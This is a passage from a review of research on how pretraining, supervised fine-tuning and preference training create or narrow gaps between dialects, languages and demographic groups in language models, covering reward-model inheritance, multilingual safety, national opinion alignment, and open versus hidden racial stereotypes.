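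Elle's results seem to conflict with those of Mire and colleagues partly because the two studies varied different things. Mire and colleagues compared answers in different dialects, while Elle compared questions. Only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt affects training, so a reward model could score every answer to an AAE question half a point lower without putting AAE speakers at any disadvantage. Elle's measure compares scores across two prompts, so it cannot show whether the rewards would lead to worse answers.

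Mire and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of accuracy and reply dialect by comparing answers to the same prompt, but those tests used only machine-made text. Neither study compared two answers to the same AAE prompt using text written by AAE speakers, the comparison that would best predict what a language model learns.

### Gaps that exist before preference training

Elle found differences between the dialects in models that had received no preference training. She gave nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families the same reasoning problems in SAE and AAE and measured their prediction loss, which is higher when a model gives the next token a lower probability. All nine had a higher loss on AAE, by 0.56 on average, so the typical token in an AAE problem got about 57% of the probability that the typical token in the SAE version got.

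She also compared gradients. A text's gradient is the set of small changes to a model's parameters that would make the model better at predicting that text. Two gradients that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The SAE and AAE versions of one problem had an average similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated problems in SAE. Training on a problem in SAE may therefore help a model less than expected with the same problem in AAE. But randomly deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE problem lowered the similarity almost as much, to 0.36. The measure seems very sensitive to unfamiliar spelling and wording, whether or not they belong to a dialect.

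Tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, does not fully explain these gaps. AAE tweets took slightly more tokens per word than their SAE versions. When Elle gave nine instruction-tuned models the reasoning problems one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. With normal tokenization, a simple classifier could identify a problem's dialect from the models' internal states with at least 99% accuracy. A reward model built from such a language model would have the information needed to treat the two dialects differently.

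Recent models still reason less accurately about problems in AAE. The table shows some of Elle's results when models worked step by step.

| Model | Accuracy in SAE | Accuracy in AAE | Absolute gap | Ratio of error rates (AAE to SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 points | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 points | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 points | 1.13 |
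| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 points | 1.05 |

GPT-5.5 had a smaller absolute gap than either Llama model but a larger relative gap, making about a third more errors in AAE. Unfamiliar spelling is probably not the main reason for these gaps. In a separate comparison, the AAE versions lowered models' accuracy by about 3.1 points, while random character changes and translations into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points.

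The SAE problems come from well-known public benchmarks, so models may have seen them, or very similar text, during pretraining. This could lower prediction loss and raise accuracy on the SAE problems even if the models have no general weakness in AAE. Elle replaced the function names in coding problems to reduce the effect of memorization, but the rest of the wording could still be familiar.

Elle's experiments show that base models already handle the two dialects differently, so preference annotators cannot have caused all of the disadvantage. She also concludes that every stage of building a language model adds to it. Her experiments cannot establish this, because she trained no models, and she acknowledges that they do not show when the gaps arise.

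### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model starts out as a language model, which already has tendencies before it is trained on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how far these tendencies survive that training. They gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variations of "Freedom".

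Across the ten models, those built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built from Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave these words, both before and after instruction tuning.

They then trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built from Qwen still differed from the other two even with that much data. A pair of reward models from another research group kept a large gap after more than 630,000 preference pairs, but the method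 used to train them was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

This experiment shows that the starting model affects rewards even when the annotators' judgments are identical. The starting model can then influence a chatbot in two ways, through the reward model and through the penalty for moving away from the reference model. However, most of the evidence comes from one-word answers about values, and Christian and colleagues did not test dialects.

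Elle's results suggest that the starting model may matter for dialect as well. The Allen Institute for AI built two reward models from Llama 3.1 8B. The one built from the base version scored answers 0.41 points higher after SAE questions than after AAE questions, while the one built from the instruction-tuned version scored them 0.19 points higher after AAE questions. These scores compare answers to different prompts, so they may not show how either reward model ranks answers to the same question.

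If a reward model scores AAE answers too low, the annotators may have disliked AAE, or the model may have started with a weakness that their judgments did little to correct. The second explanation is plausible because preference datasets contain little AAE. A hundred thousand pairs in SAE might change how a reward model ranks "Love" and "Freedom" without teaching it much about AAE. Researchers could test the second explanation by repeating Christian and colleagues' experiment with answers in AAE.

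## Before and after fine-tuning: accuracy across dialects and languages

Base models already predict African American English (AAE) less well than Standard American English (SAE), and reward models inherit some of their starting model's tendencies. To find out whether fine-tuning widens, shrinks or preserves such gaps, Ryan and colleagues gave models the same tests before and after fine-tuning, and also tested the intermediate checkpoint where developers had released it. The tests covered three varieties of English, nine languages and opinions from seven countries.

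The nine main models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters each, so they are old and small by current standards. Two are base models, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral v0.1, and the other seven are fine-tuned versions of them.

| Base model | After SFT | After preference fine-tuning | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Not released | Llama 2 Chat | People |
| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | GPT-4 |
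| Mistral v0.1 | Mistral SFT | Zephyr | GPT-4 |
| Mistral v0.1 | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling | GPT-4 |

Three of the four final models learned from GPT-4, so only Llama 2 Chat could directly reflect human annotators' preferences. Without its SFT checkpoint, the researchers could not separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

### Three varieties of English

The dialect test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by English speakers from the US, India and Nigeria. One player describes a secret word without using forbidden words, and a partner tries to guess it. In one American game, the player describes the head of a company whose phones carry a bitten-fruit symbol, and the answer is Steve Jobs. The researchers dropped games that the players reported failing, cut each remaining transcript just before the correct guess, and asked the model for the word.

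Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 guessed correctly about 5% of the time and Mistral about 8%, and accuracy differed by only about one percentage point across the three varieties. SFT raised Mistral's accuracy for all three, but by very different amounts.

| Gain over Mistral v0.1, in percentage points | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
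| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

The largest gap in any fine-tuned model was 17.1 points. The relative gap grew as well. If its starting accuracy was about 8%, Mistral SFT would have reached roughly 37% for US English and 23% for Indian English. Its error rate for Indian English would then be about 1.2 times its rate for US English, though the two rates were almost equal at the start.

Preference fine-tuning had much less effect. Accuracy on US English rose significantly from Mistral SFT to Zephyr. No change from OpenChat to Starling was significant, although Nigerian English had the largest drop. Ryan and colleagues take this as a sign that preference fine-tuning also widens the gap, but the evidence is weak, because a significant gain for one group and a nonsignificant gain for another do not establish that the two gains differ.

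Even the large effect of SFT is hard to interpret, because when a base model fails more than 90% of the time, any accuracy gap between groups is likely to be small.

The games were also not matched, since each group played its own rounds, and two Indian players might use clues that rely on shared local knowledge. If their games were harder for a model for reasons unrelated to dialect, the difference would barely show at 8% accuracy but could be obvious at 30%, so comparing the gap before and after SFT would not correct for it.

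Results for two Chinese model families were less uniform. Yi-6B, which 01.AI fine-tuned with SFT alone, gained 7.4 points for Indian English, 4.0 for US English and 2.4 for Nigerian English. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B at first seemed to get worse with fine-tuning, because the chat version explained its guesses and ran into a limit of ten tokens per answer. With a limit of 100 tokens, it improved and did best on US English.

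SFT can also coincide with a narrower dialect gap. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained three newer models on about 20 million tokens of text from 18 varieties of English. They then applied SFT with ordinary instruction data, followed by preference fine-tuning. Their tests included GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, and VALUE, the version that Ziems and colleagues converted to AAE with grammar rules. Subtracting each model's VALUE score from its GLUE score gives a rough measure of the gap, in percentage points:

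| Model | At the start | After training on varieties of English | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3 | 8.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.9 |

The negative numbers for Qwen suggest that the two averages are not fully comparable, so the changes are more informative than the levels. Most of the narrowing had happened by the end of SFT. DPO and two reinforcement learning methods then moved the gap by at most about one point, which is consistent with the small effect of preference fine-tuning in the guessing games.

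The gap between SAE and AAE sometimes narrowed with little improvement for AAE users. Llama's score in AAE rose only from 43.2% to 43.8% during SFT, and its gap shrank mainly because its score in SAE fell from 52.9% to 49.3%. Qwen improved much more in AAE, from 56.1% to 65.6%, but it also lost about four points in SAE.

Painter and colleagues conclude that preference fine-tuning barely affects benchmark scores but visibly changes how a model writes. This fits the AAE gap better than it fits some of their other tests. For instance, Qwen's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 54% to 74% with DPO.

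Their preference data were also unusual because the preferred answer was a dialect version of the rejected one. Speakers of Australian, Indian and Northern British English judged answers from a Llama model trained only on their own variety to be more dialectal than answers from one trained on all three. But the method that optimized most aggressively for the automatic dialect score did not produce the answers that people found most dialectal. An accuracy test would not detect these differences in how a reply sounds to the user.

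Greater overall ability has not removed dialect gaps either, since Elle still found one for AAE reasoning problems in GPT-5.5.

### Languages in the SFT data

Ryan and colleagues tested models in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. In Belebele, a reading comprehension test, the models answered 900 multiple-choice questions about the same translated passages in each language. In TyDiQA, they had to extract the answer to a question from a paragraph.

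The developers built most of these models as English assistants, yet fine-tuning helped in many other languages. Reading comprehension improved significantly in most languages and did not fall significantly in any. Answer extraction improved in most languages for Tülu and Starling, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine languages. Every final model became less accurate at extracting answers in Bengali, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu and 0.8% for Starling.

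The researchers attribute this pattern mainly to the SFT data. The 13.1% of Tülu's data that was not in English included 23,293 examples in Korean, 9,137 in Russian and 3,761 in Indonesian, but only 71 in Bengali. Starling's SFT data drew on some of the same sources, while Zephyr's was almost entirely English.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared finished models that differed in much more than their mix of languages. The gains also did not close the gap with English. On reading comprehension, Tülu improved in all nine languages, but most in English.

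*English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of language mix directly with 220 SFT runs. Each run trained one of five base models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families to solve math problems or call software tools. Some runs used only English examples, and others added translations of the same examples in one more language. The table shows the median gain in accuracy from adding that language.

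| Language of the test | Math | Tool calls | Share of comparisons in which the bilingual model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 8.4 points | 9.3 points | 88% |
| Another language, not in the training data | 1.6 points | 3.4 points | 74% |
| English | 3.4 points | 0.9 points | 75% |

The added language gained the most, so its gap with English usually narrowed, and English improved too. Since the bilingual runs had twice as many examples, some of the benefit may have come from extra training on the same problems. As the mix grew to as many as ten languages, low-resource languages (those with little digital text available for training) kept improving while high-resource ones leveled off. Gains were smaller for Telugu, a low-resource language unlike those in the mix, which was tested but never used in training.

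These fine-tuning runs used no preference data, but they considerably changed the gaps between language groups. A developer's choice of example answers can therefore favor speakers of one language before anyone collects preference data.

### Preference training in many languages

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) isolated the preference stage by starting with Aya 23 8B, a model trained for 23 languages with SFT but no preference fine-tuning. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two answers to each, one from a model that wrote directly in the target language and one machine-translated from the output of a mainly English model.

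A reward model from Cohere chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained Aya on these choices with DPO or an online reinforcement learning method, in which the reward model scores new answers during training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with the original Aya's. The table gives the trained model's win percentage minus its loss percentage, so zero means no improvement.

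| Preference data | DPO, English | DPO, average of 23 languages | Online RL, English | Online RL, average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 18.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 22.0 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 8.0 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 26.5 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

Preference training in English alone helped other languages somewhat, and adding languages helped more. The transfer was strongest with online reinforcement learning. After training on five languages, the model's margin over the original Aya was 19.4 points in the 18 languages it had not trained on, compared with 7.3 points in the 22 unseen languages after training only in English.

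English still gained more than the average language in six of the eight runs, which suggests that preference training often widened the gap in answer quality between English and other languages, even though both improved. Most of these differences are uncertain because the English test had only 200 prompts, which gives each English result a margin of error of about 12 points. The difference is clearest in three of the four DPO runs, where English gained 15 to 17 points more than the average. With 50,000 prompts spread over all 23 languages, the difference disappeared.

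These results are weak evidence of what speakers of the 23 languages want, since no speaker of Turkish or Vietnamese chose between the answers. The reward model marked the translated answer as worse 91% of the time, so the training largely taught Aya to avoid text that reads like a translation, which many users would welcome.

Preference training changed Aya's accuracy very little. On a multilingual knowledge test, the original model scored 48.2%, the DPO version 48.5%, and the reinforcement learning version 48.0%. On math problems, they scored 36.6%, 36.1%, and 35.1%, respectively. As in the dialect studies, preference training affected how good the answers seemed more than how often they were correct.

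Many reward models are less accurate outside English. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench, the test that Mire and colleagues converted to AAE, into 23 languages and tested about two dozen reward models on it. Compared with English, language models acting as judges lost about 3 points of accuracy on average, while models that output a numerical score and models trained with DPO each lost more than 8. The average loss in the AAE test was 4 points, though machine translation and dialect conversion introduce different errors.

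Among the ten best reward models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 points on general conversation and 2.3 points on reasoning, where one answer is usually correct. Two of them lost about 20 points on conversation. Scores were generally higher for languages with more training data, and better translations raised scores by 1 to 3 points.

The benchmark uses the same preferred answer in every language. Gureja and colleagues asked speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between some of the translated answers, and the speakers at first agreed with the original labels 80% to 87% of the time. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the researchers filtered the translations and discussed disputed items with the speakers. Most of the disagreements arose when a speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, which the researchers treated as a mistake. That makes sense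 for a safety test, but it means the benchmark measures how consistently a reward model applies a standard first set in English. The study did not test whether a reward model's errors carry over to a language model trained with it.

A reward can also harm non-English users by leaving something out. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen3-4B through several stages of training on competition mathematics, checking whether the model's answers were correct, whether it wrote its reasoning in the user's language, and whether it finished. The table averages results for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

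| Model | Correct answers | Reasoning in the user's language | Unfinished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% |
| After further SFT in six languages | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% |
| After SFT, then RL that rewards correctness | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| After SFT, then RL that rewards correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The released model solved most of the problems, but it almost never reasoned in Spanish, French or Arabic. Someone who asked in Arabic would get an explanation in English, a failure that accuracy scores do not measure. Further supervised fine-tuning fixed this, but accuracy fell, even in English, and the model often got stuck repeating itself in the other languages.

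Reinforcement learning stopped the repetition, and its effect on language depended on the reward. If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ measures from 0 to 1 how far the reasoning is in the requested language, the reward in the final phase of the language-aware training was

$$R = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$$

The reward is 1 for a correct solution in the user's language, 0.7 for a correct solution in English, and 0 for a wrong solution. An earlier phase added separate scores for correctness ($C$) and language ($\ell$), as $0.7C + 0.3\ell$, so the model was rewarded for wrong answers in the right language. When the reward did not depend on language, the model went back to reasoning in English.

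The rewards came from a program that checked answers rather than from human preferences, and the researchers trained each version only once. The same thing could also happen with human feedback if annotators judge only the final answer or see only English explanations, because the reward model would then get no data on which language users want the explanation in.

### Safety across languages

Safety training also works better in some languages than in others. *All Languages Matter*, an early comparison published in 2023, found that four widely used models gave unsafe answers more often in every non-English language tested than in English. It examined finished models, so it could not show which stage of training produced the difference.

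In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) examined the stages of training. They gave Llama 2 requests that a safe model should refuse, in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The base model gave unsafe answers at similarly high rates in both groups. The researchers then translated Anthropic's early preference data into all the languages, in balanced amounts, and used the translations for SFT followed by RLHF.

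SFT made the model safer in both high-resource and low-resource languages, but much more so in the high-resource ones. RLHF then undid part of that improvement in both groups and left the gap between them about as wide as it was after SFT. Meta's own Llama 2 Chat was safer overall than either version but had an even wider gap. As in the word-guessing games, the gap appeared once training succeeded for some users.

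The reward model's accuracy helps explain why RLHF did so poorly. The model picked the safer of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages it did so 49.4% of the time, no better than chance, so it gave reinforcement learning almost no useful signal.

Differences between annotators cannot explain this gap, because the same judgments were translated into every language. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the scarcity of pretraining text in low-resource languages. In support, they show that a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining was slightly safer after SFT in both groups of languages. Poor translation is another possible cause. The researchers used machine translation for the training data, the test requests and the model's replies, and machine translation tends to be worst in the languages where the model did worst.

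Users of low-resource languages also got less relevant replies. The share of responses that were relevant to the request, whether the model complied or refused, rose from 33.0% in the base model to 90.8% in Llama 2 Chat for high-resource languages, but only from 24.8% to 36.8% for low-resource languages. These tests used models from 2023, so the size of the gaps may be quite different today.

### Opinions and cultural norms

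Fine-tuning can also change whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in the US, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. For example, 86% of Jordanians and 16% of Americans said that drinking alcohol was morally unacceptable. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers with the percentages of people in each country who chose them. Identical distributions get a similarity score of 100%.

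They then subtracted the model's similarity to another country from its similarity to the US. A positive number means the model is closer to American opinion than to the other country's.

| Compared with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The other fine-tuned models showed similar trends. The base models were closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but after fine-tuning all of them were closer to American opinion. Their relative closeness to German and Australian opinion did not change significantly. The Chinese-built Qwen and Yi did not move toward Chinese opinion relative to American opinion, so the developer's home country does not seem to determine which country's opinion a model moves toward.

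These shifts are small, and American annotators may not have caused them. Most of the models learned from GPT-4's judgments, and their SFT data were mostly in English. Fine-tuning also changes how a model handles multiple-choice questions, which could alter how closely its answers resemble those of people in every country, even if it learned nothing about their opinions.

The reward model behind Starling had clearer national preferences. The researchers collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, only Morocco ranked above the US. For the roughly 20 countries that Gallup had asked Americans about, the model's ranking closely matched theirs, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll. Its top ten included Botswana, Senegal and Tunisia, so it did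 not simply favor rich Western countries, but many countries in central Africa and the Middle East ranked low.

Starling, the language model trained with this reward model, ranked countries much as Mistral and the other models built from Mistral did, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's. The researchers based the language models' rankings on the probability each model assigned to the same answers. This is an imperfect test of opinion, because a sentence can be improbable simply because the country's name is rare.

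Ryan and colleagues suggest that the reward had no effect because questions like these did not come up in training. Reinforcement learning changes a model through its answers to the training prompts, so a bias about countries may have no effect if no prompts ask about them. Likewise, if the training prompts contain no AAE, a reward model's bias about AAE may do little harm, but training is also unlikely to correct the base model's weaknesses in the dialect.

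Fine-tuning can shift the cultural attitudes of different models in opposite directions. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, June 2026) tests whether models favor following a local custom or allowing someone's personal preference. For instance, a dinner guest in India might want to start eating while the food is hot, although custom is to wait for the host. The paper compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, but does not separate the effects of SFT from those of preference fine-tuning. After tuning, Llama became much more willing to allow the personal preference, and Qwen slightly more. DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward following the custom, Mistral more than DeepSeek.

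The country in the scenario affected the models' choices much more than the age or gender of the people involved. Models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings and favored custom more often in much of Asia and the Middle East. Borah and colleagues also gave the scenarios to people in five countries, who agreed with one another least when judging situations in their own culture. The models could often match the majority's choice but were poor at predicting how divided people were, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. A model that has learned to respect a country's customs could therefore give poor advice to a user from that country who does not share them.

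## Before and after fine-tuning: open and hidden stereotypes

Accuracy tests can miss stereotyped answers, such as career advice that differs by gender. In comparisons of stereotypes before and after fine-tuning, the results depend heavily on how the prompt indicates the user's group. Open stereotypes appear when the prompt names the group, while hidden ones appear when a cue such as dialect implies it. First names fall somewhere between these two cases.

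### Stereotypes linked to names

Eloundou and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that preference fine-tuning reduces a disparity, because they could test OpenAI's models before and after reinforcement learning. They collected 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT users and had the models answer each one several times, changing only the user's stored name. To compare responses by gender, they used 30 names from US Social Security data. ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats at the time, through its memory feature or a profile the user had written.

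GPT-4o then judged pairs of answers, one for a woman's name and one for a man's. The net measure is the share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype minus the share that reverse it.

One prompt asked for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model suggests education projects to women with probability $w$ and to men with probability $m$, and engineering projects otherwise. A random pair fits the stereotype with probability $w(1-m)$ and reverses it with probability $(1-w)m$. The net rate is

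$$w(1-m) - (1-w)m = w - m$$

If the name makes no difference, $w$ equals $m$ and the net rate is zero, however much the answers vary by chance. If women get education projects 60% of the time and men 50%, then 30% of pairs fit the stereotype and 20% reverse it, so the net rate is 10%, which equals the effect of the name.

In GPT-4o mini, reversed pairs were about a tenth as common as stereotyped ones, so chance explained little of what the judge found. The net rate was below 0.1% on random chats for every finished model and was highest in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. Names stored in memory produced about twice as much stereotyping as names in a written profile, possibly because the profile came with instructions to ignore it unless the request was directly related.

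To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers compared four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models with earlier versions saved after SFT. They used 18 tasks that had shown bias and a random sample of chats. Stereotyping fell in every task. The best-fit line relating the final models' rates to the rates after SFT has a slope of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.24), so a task with a net rate of 5% after SFT would have a rate of about 1% in the final model. This slope implies that bias shrank by a factor of about 4.8, which is consistent with the researchers' description of the final biases as roughly 3 to 12 times smaller.

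The caption of their graph seems to have the axes swapped. It puts the final model on the horizontal axis and the earlier model on the vertical one, but also states that every point lies below the diagonal. With those labels, points below the diagonal would mean that reinforcement learning increased stereotyping in every task. The slope and the researchers' conclusions make sense only if the horizontal axis shows the rate before reinforcement learning and the vertical axis the rate afterwards.

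The reduction is large, but its cause is less certain. According to the caption, other measures taken after SFT may have contributed. The paper also does not identify who supplied the feedback or what instructions they followed, so the improvement could reflect annotators' own preferences, OpenAI's policies or both. The comparison starts after SFT, so it cannot show whether SFT itself raised or lowered stereotyping.

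The model may also have become more uniform. In the ECE example, suppose training led the model to suggest engineering to almost everyone, so that only 4% of women and 3% of men got education projects. The net rate would fall from 10% to 1%, but women would go from 1.2 times as likely as men to get education projects to 1.33 times as likely. Fewer users would get a stereotyped answer, which is a benefit, but the model would be no less sensitive to names in relative terms. Eloundou and colleagues do not report how much the variety of answers changed.

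### Limits of the name test

GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, and found no significant difference in quality by gender or race. The ratings cover only the finished model, so they do not show whether reinforcement learning closed a gap or there had never been one.

The researchers did find small differences in style. When asked which answer used simpler language, GPT-4o chose the woman's in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Its choices on this question correlated only moderately with people's (0.48), so users might not notice the difference.

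The before-and-after comparison covers only gender, where the judge is most reliable. It therefore provides no evidence about whether reinforcement learning reduced racial stereotypes.

Using OpenAI's own model as the judge probably did not distort the gender result, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did (correlations of 0.85 and 0.84, against 0.86). For Hispanic names, the correlation with people's judgments was 0.69 for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 0.34 for GPT-4o, so another judge might have given more reliable results for that group.

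All the prompts were in English, and most of the information about names came from US sources. The researchers tested only the first message of each conversation. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, because the chats are private and OpenAI has not released the models it saved before reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has continued to use a version of the test. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report from April 2026, OpenAI describes more than 600 prompts chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. The user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o still judges the answers, and OpenAI divides the result by 10 because it considers the prompts about ten times harder than ordinary use.

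| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.1 and finds no clear difference between GPT-5.5 and the two models released in between, so there is no sign of steady progress. The scores cannot be compared with the 2024 rates because those came from different prompts. They also cover only finished models, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning still reduces stereotyping as much as it did in 2024. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, again comparing only male and female names.

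### Race named and race implied by dialect

Language models can respond very differently to a user's dialect than to a name or a stated identity. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models with matched-guise probing, using texts in African American English and Standardized American English. They also asked the models directly about African Americans.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, had the widest discrepancy between open and hidden stereotypes. When the prompt named African Americans, the five adjectives the models associated most strongly with the group were all positive, such as "brilliant". When the prompt contained AAE and did not mention race, the top five were all negative, such as "lazy".

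The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models associated AAE speakers more with jobs such as cook and guard, and less with jobs such as professor and economist. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with AAE texts and 22.8% with SAE texts. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older models trained without human feedback, also treated AAE speakers more harshly in both kinds of trial, so feedback cannot be the original source of the prejudice.

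The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, to estimate what the feedback changed. In the table, strength is the score based on the 1933 stereotypes. Favorability is the average rating of the top adjectives, from −2 for very negative to 2 for very positive.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Favorability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
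| Strength, AAE text | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favorability, AAE text | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Of the four changes, only the two for open stereotypes were significant. The discrepancy grew because the model's open associations improved while its hidden ones stayed about the same. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger hidden prejudice, but this comparison does not support that claim. With only nine prompt wordings per model, it does not rule the claim out either. The 95% confidence interval for the change in hidden strength, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.02 to 0.09, so the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than 50%.

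The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback either, because GPT-3.5 also had newer pretraining text and had gone through SFT. If the newer text strengthened the hidden stereotypes and the feedback weakened them, the two effects could cancel out and look like no change. Better filtering of the pretraining text could explain part of the improvement in the open stereotypes. Size may help explain the wide gap between open and hidden stereotypes in GPT-4, because larger models in the study generally showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice.

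Hofmann and colleagues suggest that feedback left the hidden stereotypes unchanged because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers equally. This is plausible because an annotator can easily reject an answer that insults Black people, but would have to compare the answers to an AAE prompt and its SAE equivalent to notice that one speaker was treated worse.

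### When "black" could mean a color

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested the same model, Llama 3 70B, before and after fine-tuning, so both versions had the same pretraining. Their results combine the effects of SFT and preference fine-tuning because they did not test the stages in between.

In the open version of the test, the model rated how much it agreed that, for example, black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". In the hidden version, the model itself assigned "black" to one of the two words and "white" to the other. The test covered weapons, guilt and negative words in general. An unbiased model would reject the statements in the open version and link "black" to the negative word half the time in the hidden one.

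Fine-tuning reduced agreement with the open stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the hidden version, however, the share of answers that linked "black" to the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, so at face value, fine-tuning made the hidden bias much worse.

Part of the rise may have come from the model becoming more competent, since a base model that often answers at random will score near 50% whatever associations it has learned. The researchers also took only the model's most likely answer each time, so the figures show how consistently the model leaned one way but not how strongly. A model that gave the stereotyped answer a probability of 55% on every prompt would get a bias score of 100%.

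The words "black" and "white" are also ambiguous. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model to treat them purely as colors, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction. When they replaced the colors with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%, meaning the model gave the negative word to the White name more often. The model may have learned to associate the color black with mourning and threat without applying that association to Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging how an answer might affect a reader, but it makes the 91.4% weak evidence of how the model would treat a Black user.

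The researchers propose that the fine-tuned model no longer detects race in ambiguous prompts. They suggest that it has learned to suppress stereotypes when it detects race, so interpreting "black" as a color doesn't trigger the suppression.

They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B by looking at its activations, the numbers that represent each word as the model processes it. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the association prompts into a question about whether a word referred to race or color, and measured the change in each answer's probability. The score is the change for "color" minus the change for "race", so a positive number means the model treated the words as colors.

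| Source of the activations | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", no explanation | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The base model kept both meanings open. The fine-tuned model treated the ambiguous words as colors and the names as signs of race.

If race blindness causes the bias, strengthening the model's representation of race should reduce it. When the researchers inserted activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", the rate of stereotyped answers in the fine-tuned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, a little over half the way to 50%. Inserting them in early layers reduced the rate most, while inserting them in later layers had little effect. This is good evidence that representing "black" and "white" as colors contributes to the result, at least in this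 model.

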